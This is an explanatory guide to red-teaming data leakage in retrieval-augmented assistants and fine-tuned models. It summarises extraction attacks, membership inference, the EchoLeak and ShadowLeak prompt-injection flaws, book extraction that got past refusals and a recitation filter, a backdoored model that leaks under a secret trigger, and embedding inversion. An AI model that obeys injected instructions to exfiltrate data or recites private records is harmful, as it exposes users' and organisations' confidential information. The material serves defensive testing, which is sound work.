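The simplest case is a permission failure, in which the system gives a user text from a document the user has no right to read. In the example assistant, a marketing employee might ask about pay and get an answer drawn from the salary folder. Other leaks involve text that the model may use but shouldn't copy out. For instance, a publisher could sell answers based on its medical handbook but not want any customer to reassemble the handbook from them. In what researchers call membership inference, a user learns only that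 a certain document is in the corpus. Even that is sensitive if the document is someone's file at an addiction clinic.

Better permission checks would protect the salary folder but not the handbook, since every customer is allowed to ask about it. A red team therefore has to test for each kind of leak separately. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, adds that exposure to outsiders and failures of internal access control can occur together.

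### Where a system can check permissions

When an employee opens a file, the document system checks that person's rights. The example assistant's ingestion and search accounts bypass this check, so the original permissions protect the copies only if the developers carry them across and enforce them again. They can do so at three points:

| Where the check happens | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
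| Before the search | The database searches only passages that this user may read | The stored permissions may be out of date |
| After the search | Code drops forbidden passages before the model receives them | It may leave too few passages, and a second route to the database may skip it |
| In the answer | A filter compares the answer with restricted text | The model has already read the text, and a paraphrase can pass |

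Suppose a marketing employee asks about pay bands, and three of the five closest passages come from a salary folder the employee may not read. A permission check after the search removes those three and leaves the model with two. The developers could fetch 50 passages and keep the first five that the employee may read, but checking permissions before the search avoids the problem because the search then covers only permitted passages.

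The permission check before the search relies on a stored list of readers, which can become outdated. Suppose Ana moves from payroll to marketing, and payroll removes her from the salary folder. This doesn't change the text of any document, so if the nightly ingestion job checks only for edited text, it won't update the list, and Ana can keep getting salary information from the assistant for years.

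A live check with the document system would catch this, but the example assistant would need 50,000 extra checks a day, one for each passage retrieved. The company could filter on the stored list first, then check only the final five passages live. It would also need to keep saved answers separate for each user, because an answer written for a payroll officer could otherwise go to the next person who asks the same question.

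The ticketing tool needs its own permission check because its service account can read every IT ticket, including any in which a colleague has pasted a password. Unless the tool checks whether the person asking is allowed to see a ticket, it can reveal that ticket even if the corpus is filtered perfectly.

Even a refusal can reveal that a document exists, so the assistant should give the same reply whether a document is missing or forbidden.

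### Why an instruction is not an access control

An access control compares a user's verified identity with a list and withholds the text from anyone who isn't on it. If a developer instead adds a line to the system prompt, such as "Discuss salaries only with payroll staff", the model receives the salary text every time and has to decide whether to use it. Any user can also write "I work in payroll", whether or not it's true.

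In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a RAG system built on the small open model Llama 3 8B and found that adding the instruction "Do not repeat any content from the context" barely reduced the leakage. Their score for how much text the attack reconstructed fell from 88.88 to 87.57. They also changed how the model handles the order of its input, so that it treats the question and the documents as one group, separate from the system prompt. That cut the score to 58.03, or to 52.34 when combined with the instruction, which is still more than half the original score.

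Newer models may follow such an instruction more reliably, but the company would have to retest this every time it changed models. A passage that never reaches the model cannot appear in its answer, whichever model the company uses.

### Asking the model to repeat its documents

Early attacks asked for the text directly. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that combined text to steer the search with a command to repeat whatever the search returned. They built one corpus from 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and another from 200,000 doctor-patient dialogues. The search returned two documents per prompt.

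An attacker who would accept any text from the documents used a random piece of a web page as the steering text. With GPT-3.5 and the Enron corpus, 116 of 250 prompts produced at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) copied from an email. To get specific information, such as a phone number, the attacker used steering text that resembled the words that usually come before it. In that test, 250 prompts extracted 205 pieces of personal information from the emails. A request about a particular disease similarly returned patients' dialogues about it, 148 of them with GPT-3.5.

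Fetching more documents per prompt did not increase leaks much. Zeng and colleagues varied the number from one to four with a small Llama model and found that leaks grew far more slowly than the number of documents retrieved, probably because the model tended to copy only part of what it received. The wording of the command mattered more. A very long command dominated the embedding, so different prompts retrieved the same documents, while a very short one didn't make clear what the model should repeat.

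Qi and colleagues also attacked finished products. They chose 25 GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT whose creators can upload files, from fields such as law, finance and medicine. All 25 disclosed text from those files, 17 after one query and the rest after two. The researchers then used 100 questions to see how much of a whole corpus they could recover:

| Experiment | Corpus | Questions | Model | Defences | Recovered |
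|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 500,000 emails | 250 | GPT-3.5 | The model's safety training | 208 close copies, about 0.04% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 200,000 medical dialogues | 250 | GPT-3.5 | The model's safety training | 112 close copies, about 0.06% |
| Qi and colleagues | A novel of 77,000 words | 100 | A custom GPT | Those built into the product | 41.73% |
| Qi and colleagues | Wikipedia articles, 1,569,000 words | 100 | A custom GPT | Those built into the product | 3.22% |

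The attack extracted 41.73 per cent of the novel, or about 32,000 words, and 3.22 per cent of the articles, or about 50,000 words. A percentage is therefore a poor measure of how well an attack works unless the size of the corpus is also given. The model may also have known the novel, a Harry Potter book, from its training.

These results date from early 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the models. The attacks are still a useful first test, because an assistant that repeats its documents when plainly asked will also fail against anything subtler. The results also prompted defences. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found that summarising the retrieved text before the model answers halves the success of extraction, while re-ranking barely affects it.

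### Extraction with ordinary questions

A filter can recognise a request to repeat all documents. *Connect the Dots* (2026) calls such requests explicit attacks and contrasts them with implicit attacks, in which the attacker asks harmless-looking questions and pieces the corpus together from legitimate answers.

In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) automated the implicit kind of attack. Their attacker knows only the general topic of the corpus. A language model lists concepts related to that topic and writes a natural question about one of them. If the system refuses or answers off topic, the attacker avoids similar concepts afterwards. If the answer is useful, the attacker picks a new concept that is fairly close to the answer but as far as possible from the question, so that the next search reaches nearby documents that the system hasn't yet returned. When the answers start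 to repeat, the attacker starts again from a different concept.

The researchers asked 256 questions of each corpus, using Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 as the answering models. They claim to extract over 91 per cent of text chunks, which is easy to misread as 91 per cent of the corpus. The figure is what they call extraction efficiency, the number of different documents retrieved divided by the number the search would have returned if it had never repeated itself. In one of their tests, the system passed four documents to the model per question. If it did so throughout, 256 questions could reach at most 1,024 documents, and the results for Llama without defences imply these shares:

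| Corpus | Entries | Extraction efficiency | Different entries reached | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon descriptions | 1,270 | 0.61 | 625 | 49% |
| Legal contracts | 14,000 | 0.58 | 594 | 4% |
| Harry Potter questions | 26,000 | 0.67 | 686 | 3% |
| Medical dialogues | 112,000 | 0.87 | 891 | 0.8% |
| Natural Questions | 5,330,000 | 0.65 | 666 | 0.01% |

Even these shares overstate how much text was extracted, because Wang and colleagues count a document as extracted if the search retrieved it and the system gave an answer, although the answer may contain only a little of it. They also built a copy of the Pokémon system from the answers to 512 questions. The copy is useful to a pirate but far from equal to the original. It got 43 per cent of multiple-choice questions right, whereas the original scored 94 per cent in a separate test.

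More worryingly, the defences tested did little to stop the new attack. An ensemble of intent detection, keyword filtering and defensive instructions stopped all three older attacks completely but barely reduced the new one's score, which was still 0.88 on the medical dialogues. Blocking answers that shared too much wording with a document did no better, because the answers were paraphrases. A detector that examined the sequence of questions caught only 24 per cent of the attacks when the researchers let it flag 10 per cent of ordinary use.

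One defence did work. Replacing a tenth of the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones cut efficiency on the Pokémon corpus to 0.13, but it also cut the share of multiple-choice questions that the system answered correctly from 92 per cent to zero. That is a surprisingly large drop for such a small change, and another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares attacks and defences under the same conditions and likewise concludes that no single defence protects completely. It also reports that the way a system indexes its documents affects how much an attacker can extract, which is a reason to test the company's own system rather than rely on published rates.

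Whether ordinary questions amount to an attack is debatable. An employee who is allowed to open every document in a folder can copy the folder directly, which is faster than questioning the assistant. For the example assistant, bulk questioning therefore adds less risk than a permission failure would. Bulk questioning matters more for a company that sells answers from a private database, because its customers have no other access to the data.

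### Why the recovered share flattens

Take a folder of 1,000 passages and suppose that each question reveals five of them at random. Any given passage has a 995 in 1,000 chance of staying hidden from one question. After q questions, the expected share recovered from a folder of N passages, at k passages per question, is:

share = 1 − (1 − k/N)^q

| Questions | Expected share recovered | New passages from the latest 200 questions |
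|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 633 |
| 400 | 87% | 232 |
| 600 | 95% | 85 |
| 800 | 98% | 31 |

At first, nearly every passage is new to the attacker. Later, the attacker already has most of the five passages each question retrieves. Without these repeats, 200 questions would have recovered the whole folder.

The curve usually flattens sooner than the formula predicts because real searches are not random, and some passages fit dozens of questions while others fit hardly any. In the 2026 benchmark, questions that were too similar often retrieved the same documents, which wasted effort. When Wang and colleagues let a language model write questions without steering them, efficiency on the medical dialogues was only 0.45.

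*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun and Küpçü, 2026) describes an attack that adjusts how different each new query must be from earlier ones, which forces the search into unexplored parts of the corpus. The paper reports that the attack recovered half a knowledge base with up to 6.77 times fewer queries than existing attacks, and extracted between 50.7 and 96.3 per cent from systems with active defences.

A large corpus is still hard to extract. If results were random, collecting half of the example assistant's 400,000 passages would take about 55,000 questions. The departing employee who asks 4,000 would collect about 19,500 passages out of a possible 20,000, since few would repeat at that scale. A small confidential folder is much easier to extract. If the permission filter failed for a salary folder of 1,000 passages, an employee could recover most of it in a day or two at 200 questions a day. A red team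 should therefore report how the share recovered from each sensitive folder grows with the number of questions asked, rather than a single percentage for the corpus.

### Finding out whether a document is there

Membership inference, which tests whether a particular document is in the system, needs a different kind of question. Earlier attackers asked the model whether a text was in its context, or gave it half the document and checked how it continued. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the attacker already has a copy of the document and asks 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it. Each question starts with a short description of the subject, so the search will find the document if it is there.

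The attacker knows the right answers and computes a score:

score = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / number of questions

Here λ is the penalty the attacker chooses for each "I don't know" response. With λ at 0.5, a system that answers 27 of 30 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" once scores (27 − 0.5)/30 = 0.88, while one that answers 16 correctly and responds "I don't know" eight times scores (16 − 4)/30 = 0.40. The attacker compares the score with the scores for similar documents known to be absent.

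Naseh and colleagues tested three scientific and medical collections of about 3,500, 23,000 and 116,000 documents. For each collection, they used 1,000 documents that were in it and 1,000 that weren't, with four answering models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The system reworded each question, a common step that disrupts cruder attacks, and then retrieved three documents. When one document from inside the collection was compared with one from outside, the inside document scored higher 93 to 99.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model and collection. The attack cost under two cents per document.

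The questions also looked normal. A GPT-4o detector flagged 1.2 per cent of them, compared with at least 62 per cent of the queries from six older attacks. Lakera, a commercial filter, flagged 5 per cent, less than the 12.6 per cent of genuine medical questions it flagged by mistake.

In practice the attack is weaker than these figures suggest, because most documents an attacker might ask about aren't in the collection. Against Llama 3.1 on the smallest collection, the attack identified 51 per cent of the documents present and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. An attacker who checks 1,000 documents, only ten of which are in the collection, should expect about five correct hits and ten false ones. The researchers had also removed near-duplicates, whereas a company folder may hold six drafts of one contract, and questions about one draft could be answered from another. Models also sometimes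 answered correctly without any document.

Many attackers lack the required copy, but a former employee who kept a file has one, as does an author who suspects that a company has indexed their book without a licence. Checking permissions before the model receives any text protects documents that the user isn't allowed to read, because the answers then can't depend on them. This doesn't help with a public assistant whose users are all allowed to query the same corpus.

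### EchoLeak

The attackers described so far ask the questions themselves, but a flaw called EchoLeak let an outsider extract documents without an account. It was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a user's emails and files, and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the fix in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

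*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines the attack. The attacker sends the victim an email with an indirect prompt injection. Once Copilot retrieves the email, the model picks out other data it can access on the victim's behalf and encodes it in a web request that delivers it to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral add in *EchoLeak* that the email had to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and its removal of links, but the victim didn't have to click anything.

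Permission checks could not have stopped this, because the user was entitled to read everything that Copilot retrieved. The attack worked because an outsider's text could determine where the data went. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the general pattern as a combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. A developer can prevent the attack by removing any one of the three. The way to send data out is often the easiest to remove, for example by having the application load images and links only from approved addresses.

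Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to both, the attacker needed no privileges. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Researchers demonstrated the attack, but Microsoft reported no known exploitation.

In June 2025, researchers reported ShadowLeak, a flaw similar to EchoLeak. Hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might see nothing in its own browser or device logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. Microsoft has since disclosed more Copilot flaws that could expose information, including *CVE 2026 42824*, a command injection flaw that it had fixed before publishing the notice. The notice doesn't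 describe the attack path, so it is unclear how closely this flaw resembles EchoLeak.

In the example assistant, a support ticket from an outsider could serve the same purpose as the email. If the helpdesk software emails ticket updates to whoever opened the ticket, an update can carry confidential text to the outsider. The red team should plant a harmless instruction in a ticket from an outside address, have a test employee ask the assistant about the ticket, and check whether a canary's text appears in the update.

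### The extraction test for the example assistant

The red team needs accounts with different access rights and eight canary documents, six in the salary folder and two in the contracts folder. Each document describes an invented employee or supplier and contains facts that nobody could guess, such as a bonus of 7,430.

| Test account | Rights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Salary folder, contracts folder and wiki | Shows that the search can find the canaries |
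| Marketing employee | Wiki only | Tests the ordinary permission check |
| Former finance manager | Wiki only, after losing the other rights during the test | Tests for stale permissions |
| Contractor | One project folder | Tests rights that apply to a single folder |

The finance manager's account is essential. If it can't get the canaries either, the other accounts' failure to do so proves nothing about permissions.

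The team should fix the number of questions in advance:

| Part of the test | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the canaries | 8 canaries × 4 accounts × 15 wordings | 480 |
| Membership inference | 8 canaries and 8 similar documents never indexed × 30 questions | 480 |
| Bulk copying | One account and a folder of 1,000 harmless test passages that it may read | 200 |
| Total | | 1,160 |

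That adds about 2 per cent to the assistant's normal traffic over five working days. The 15 wordings should include direct questions, requests to repeat the sources, and ordinary questions on related subjects. Testers run the membership test from the marketing account. With eight documents in each group, that test can detect a large difference in scores but not a small one. The bulk test can be compared with random retrieval, which would recover about 633 of the 1,000 passages.

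*LeakDojo* (2026) assumes an attacker who can send a limited number of questions, sees only the final answers and knows nothing about the system's design. The red team can ask its questions within those limits, but for each one it should save the passages found before the permission check, the passages that reached the model, and the answer. A forbidden canary that reaches the model is a permission failure even if the answer leaves it out, because another wording might reveal it.

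Testers also have to decide what counts as a leak before they start. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) measures success by how similar the output is to the sensitive text. This works for long passages but not for short facts. An answer that copies most of a salary letter but gets the figure wrong can score high, while one that reveals the correct figure in different words can score low. *RAGLeak* (2026) notes that paraphrasing makes extraction harder to detect but may lose or alter details. It also describes a model that has been tampered with to output the retrieved documents in encoded form when it receives a secret trigger, which a comparison of wording would miss.

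A better rule is to count a content leak whenever the answer lets a reader work out an invented fact that wasn't in the question. Applied to accounts without access, it gives these results:

| Answer | Record as |
|---|---|
| Copies a sentence that contains the bonus | Content leak, word for word |
| "She received a little under seven and a half thousand" | Content leak, paraphrased |
| Gives the figure in another language or in code | Content leak, encoded |
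| Mentions a salary review that the question didn't | Existence leak |
| Gives a wrong figure | No content leak, but check whether the canary reached the model |

Two testers should apply the rule separately and discuss any answers they disagree on. They should also put the same questions to the model without retrieval, to see how often it guesses correctly. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* uses a similar comparison from the attacker's side to identify which parts of an answer come from private documents. The method is over 90 per cent accurate when the corpus covers a single field.

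To test for stale permissions, the team should measure how long an account can still retrieve a document after losing access to it. The team first confirms that the former finance manager's account can retrieve a canary. The company then removes the account's rights, and the team repeats the question immediately, an hour later, and after each of the next two ingestion runs. If the account still retrieves the canary after the second run, waiting longer probably won't help, and the developers need to make the ingestion job copy permission changes as well as text changes.

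## What can be recovered from a model or from stored embeddings?

Text can leak from an AI system in ways that document permissions don't prevent. If a company trained a model on its records, the model's weights may contain parts of them, and an attacker who can query the model may be able to extract that text. A vector database contains an embedding of every passage, including the restricted ones. An attacker who has copied the database with a stolen credential may be able to reconstruct the passages from their embeddings.

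### Why a model can reproduce its training text

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in each text. The model learns general patterns from most text, but if the same sentence keeps appearing, its exact wording can become so probable that the model completes it when given the opening words. Researchers call this memorisation. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorised text.

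Repetition raises the chance of memorisation. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models leaked planted canaries at rates that rose with the canaries' exposure in training. Larger models were also generally at greater risk in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), where extraction rates for *The Great Gatsby* ranged from about 1 to 21 per cent across the models tested. None of those models had memorised much of *Orlando*, a less famous novel.

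Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a smaller dataset, can repeat private text many times. If a customer's address appears in 20 support tickets and fine-tuning makes five passes through them, the model is trained on that address 100 times.

### How researchers verify extraction

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) describes the usual test. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 word for word. A model is extremely unlikely to match 50 tokens, or about 38 words, by chance. Researchers who don't know what a model was trained on can compare its output with a large collection of text that the developer probably used.

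A test that counts only exact matches will miss near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* reports a passage that the model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. A test can also overstate memorization if the prompt gives away the answer, an objection that *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts. For example, a model that completes an employee's email address may have inferred it from the company's usual format. Testers should therefore run the same prompts on a model that was not trained on the records.

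In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that a finished product could also leak training text. They told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output training text instead. The longest exact passage was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

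### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it did so accurately, they kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers tried random variations of the request until one worked.

To measure the result, they matched the output against the book and joined matching passages separated by only a few words. They discarded anything that still had fewer than 100 matching words, then calculated:

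share recovered = words in the remaining passages / words in the book

These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Variations tried before it complied | Share recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
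| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The table can't be used to rank the models by safety, because the researchers used different settings for each one. Most of their other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and every model failed to continue it.

The safeguards were partly effective. GPT-4.1 refused to go beyond the first chapter, but it had already reproduced about 3,200 words. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text sometimes returned empty responses, but the researchers found settings that mostly avoided the filter. They notified the four companies in September 2025, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems three months later.

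Famous novels are unusually easy to extract because training collections contain many copies of them. A private letter that appeared once would be much harder to extract. An attacker would also struggle to recognise success without the original text to compare against, which Ahmed and colleagues had. Their results therefore matter more for copyright than for a company's secrets.

### What fine-tuning changes

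Fine-tuning can bring back text that a supplier's safety training had suppressed. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries from books not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output covered about 7 per cent of the average book, with no copied passage longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced over 80 per cent of some books by other authors.

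That figure needs careful interpretation because it combines 100 answers per excerpt and counts any run of five matching words. In the tests on other authors, average coverage was about 49 per cent, but only 5.6 per cent of the covered words fell in runs of 50 or more, so long copied passages made up roughly 3 per cent of a typical book. Some books were well above this. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 69 per cent of *Coraline* in long passages.

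Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, while Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books reactivates text the model memorised in its original training. A company could unintentionally weaken its supplier's protections this way, and its product might then recite copyrighted text to customers.

Fine-tuning data may also leak. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) presents an extraction attack that works better when the attacker has the original model as well as the fine-tuned one, but doesn't require it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that much of the research on extracting fine-tuning data assumes the attacker has the weights of both models. That is realistic for a model whose weights have been published or stolen, but not for one that customers can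 only query.

An outsider may be able to increase the leakage. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who can add training data but can't see the record they want. The added data made models leak that record, with extraction success rates of up to 100 per cent for language models. A company that fine-tunes on support tickets lets outsiders attempt this, because anyone who can open a ticket can write part of the training data.

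Access to memorised records is also harder to control than access to retrieved ones. A search system can withhold the salary folder from a marketing employee, but a model fine-tuned on that folder has the same weights for every user. The company should therefore remove facts that only some users may know from the fine-tuning data and keep them in a retrieval corpus with permission checks.

### Testing a fine-tuned model

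The most informative test starts before training. Suppose a company plans to fine-tune a model on 10,000 tickets. It writes 80 fake tickets, each with an invented customer and a random six-digit code. It adds 20 of them to the training data once, 20 four times and 20 sixteen times, and leaves out the last 20 as controls. After training, the red team gives the model the beginning of each fake ticket and collects 100 completions.

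A random guess at a six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. For a group of 20 tickets with 100 completions each, the chance of guessing at least one code correctly is about 0.2 per cent, so a correct code is strong evidence of memorisation. If the model outputs only codes that appeared sixteen times, removing duplicates may solve the problem. If it outputs codes that appeared once, the company needs a stronger remedy.

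If the company has already trained the model, as is often the case, the red team can follow *CTIGuardian* (2025), which removed the sensitive details from the fine-tuning data and used the remaining text as prompts. This imitates an attacker who has seen a redacted version of the records. The team checks whether the model fills in the real names and numbers, then runs the same prompts on the model from before fine-tuning to see how many it could guess without training on the records.

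### Deduplication and differential privacy

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. It is simple, but a program that looks only for exact copies will miss tickets that differ only in their dates. Deduplication also can't stop a model from memorising a record that appears once if the training makes many passes through the data.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. The training software caps each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible resulting models:

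P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, if ε is 1, including a record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which guarantees very little, although the training may protect more in practice. A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

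Differential privacy's guarantee also weakens when a record has copies. With ten identical copies and an ε of 1, the limit for removing all ten is e^10, or about 22,000, so a company should remove duplicates first. Even then, differential privacy may not stop every attack. Al Mamun and colleagues report that it blocked their poisoning attack but not a second attack that probes the model's prediction errors directly.

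The noise and the cap on influence make it harder for the model to learn rare facts, and deduplication may remove useful repetition. The loss of accuracy depends on the data, the model and ε, so a company has to measure it on its own task. It can train one version normally, one after deduplication and one with both methods, then compare their accuracy on the same unseen questions, their training time and the number of canaries they leak. If the private version answers too poorly to be useful, the company can leave the sensitive records out of training instead.

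### Turning an embedding back into text

Developers sometimes assume that nobody can read the original text from an embedding. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed otherwise with a method called vec2text. The attacker has a stolen embedding e and looks for the text x whose own embedding is most similar to it:

recovered text = the x that maximises cosine similarity(embedding of x, e)

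Nobody could try every possible text, so vec2text improves a guess step by step:

1. **Guess.** A model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings reads e and writes a first guess.
2. **Embed.** The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model that produced e.
3. **Compare.** The attacker measures how similar the new embedding is to e.
4. **Correct.** A second model receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the current guess, and writes a better one.
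5. **Repeat.** The attacker goes back to step 2 until the similarity stops rising or reaches 1.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954:

| Round | Date in the guess | Birthplace in the guess | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
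| 4 | The same, with the original comma | Ebingen | 1.00 |

The name was correct from the first round, but the date took three rounds. An attacker who stops early might therefore recover an employee's name correctly but get their salary wrong.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to newer commercial embedding models. The two papers report these rates of exact recovery:

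| Work | Embedding model | Text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Clinical notes, 32 tokens | 26% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web pages, about 32 tokens | 61% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web pages, about 81 tokens | 8% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related requests, 60–80 characters | 47% |
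| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General requests, 60–80 characters | 25% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral mistral-embed | Health-related requests, 60–80 characters | 32% |

The lower rates in the newer paper don't show that newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and followed one guess at a time, while Morris and colleagues allowed 50 and tracked several guesses at once. In the Wikipedia test, following only one guess cut exact recovery from 92 to 41 per cent. The health-related requests may also have been easy to recover because many follow a standard pattern, and Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how often a model could guess them without the embedding.

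Exact recovery is a stricter standard than an attacker needs. Although Morris and colleagues recovered only 26 per cent of the clinical notes exactly, they recovered 89 per cent of the patients' full names. (The names were fake ones that other researchers had inserted into anonymised records.)

The attack requires a copy of the embeddings, the ability to query the embedding model that produced them, and some computing power. Elaasar and Lopes trained their models for the OpenAI embeddings in about 62 hours on five graphics processors. An attacker has to do this training only once for each embedding model, and can then use the trained models on any database that relies on that embedding model.

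### Should a vector database have the same protection as its documents?

A copied vector database should have the same classification as the most sensitive documents it indexes. Both papers recommend protecting embeddings much like source text. An attacker often doesn't need to invert the embeddings, because the database stores the text of each passage beside its embedding. A company that stores only embeddings, for example with an outside hosting service, might still argue for weaker protection on the grounds that the passages are long, attackers don't know the embedding model, or the embeddings contain added noise.

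Longer texts are harder to recover from their embeddings. With OpenAI's older embeddings, exact recovery fell from 61 to 8 per cent as the average text grew from 32 to 81 tokens. Morris and colleagues didn't test anything longer than 128 tokens, and many RAG systems use longer passages than that. But reconstructions of the 81-token texts still contained most of the right words, and a few words can be enough to reveal a dismissal or a diagnosis. Text is completely protected only if the embedding model never processed it. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that embedding models discard anything beyond their input limit without warning, but developers split documents into passages partly to avoid this, so they can't rely on it for secrecy.

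Keeping the embedding model secret gives weaker protection than it might seem. An intruder with an engineer's account can probably find its name in the code, and the length of the embeddings narrows the possibilities. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the reconstruction attacks it compares all require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, vec2vec, that can extract some information without either. It learns to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. This works because different models arrange texts in similar patterns, so the attacker can match the overall shapes of the two collections without knowing any of the texts.

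The researchers translated embeddings of 50 company emails and then ran an inversion method on the results. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed information from up to 80 per cent of the emails, including names, dates and financial details, though the recovered text was fragmentary and far from an exact copy. The method also needs many embeddings. In one experiment, the translation matched the right text only 1 per cent of the time with 10,000 embeddings from the unknown model, but 81 per cent of the time with 50,000. The example assistant has 400,000. However, Jha and colleagues trained the translation on text from the same public collection for both models. A thief would have to match a company's documents to public text, which may work less well.

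Noise is the most promising defence in these papers. When Morris and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to each embedding, search quality fell by about 2 per cent, while their reconstruction score fell to 13 per cent of its original value. Ten times as much noise made search useless. But they hadn't trained their attack on noisy embeddings, and they acknowledge that doing so might restore some of its accuracy. Another proposed defence multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each embedding back to a standard length.

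Any of these obstacles might stop a particular attacker, but someone who steals the database can keep it and try again as attacks improve. It is therefore safer to give the embeddings the same access rules, retention periods and incident procedures as the documents.

### System prompts

Attackers can often get a model to reveal its system prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) used ordinary API access to extract system prompts from leading models, and concludes that current technology can't keep such prompts secret. An attacker may also find the prompt elsewhere, as the SRLabs researchers did on an error page.

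A leaked system prompt does serious damage mainly when it contains a secret, such as an API key or the terms of an unannounced deal. Developers can find these secrets more quickly and reliably by reading the prompt than by trying to extract it, and should move them elsewhere. A leaked prompt can also help an attacker plan the next step by revealing tool names or the exact wording of a restriction. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) proposes testing how much an extracted prompt helps with later attacks such as prompt injection.

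A short extraction test is still worthwhile for an unusual prompt that the company considers valuable intellectual property. Testers need to compare the output with the real prompt, because a model can generate a convincing fake.

### When to include these tests

Whether to test for training-data extraction depends mainly on whether the company's own data went into the model:

| The company's position | Test for training-data extraction? |
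|---|---|
| Rents a model by API, and the supplier doesn't train on its data | No. Check the contract and settings instead |
| Rents a model and fine-tunes it on private records | Yes, by questioning the model |
| Hosts an open model without changing it | No. The weights contain none of the company's data |
| Fine-tunes and hosts its own model | Yes, by questioning the model and by attacking a copy of the weights |

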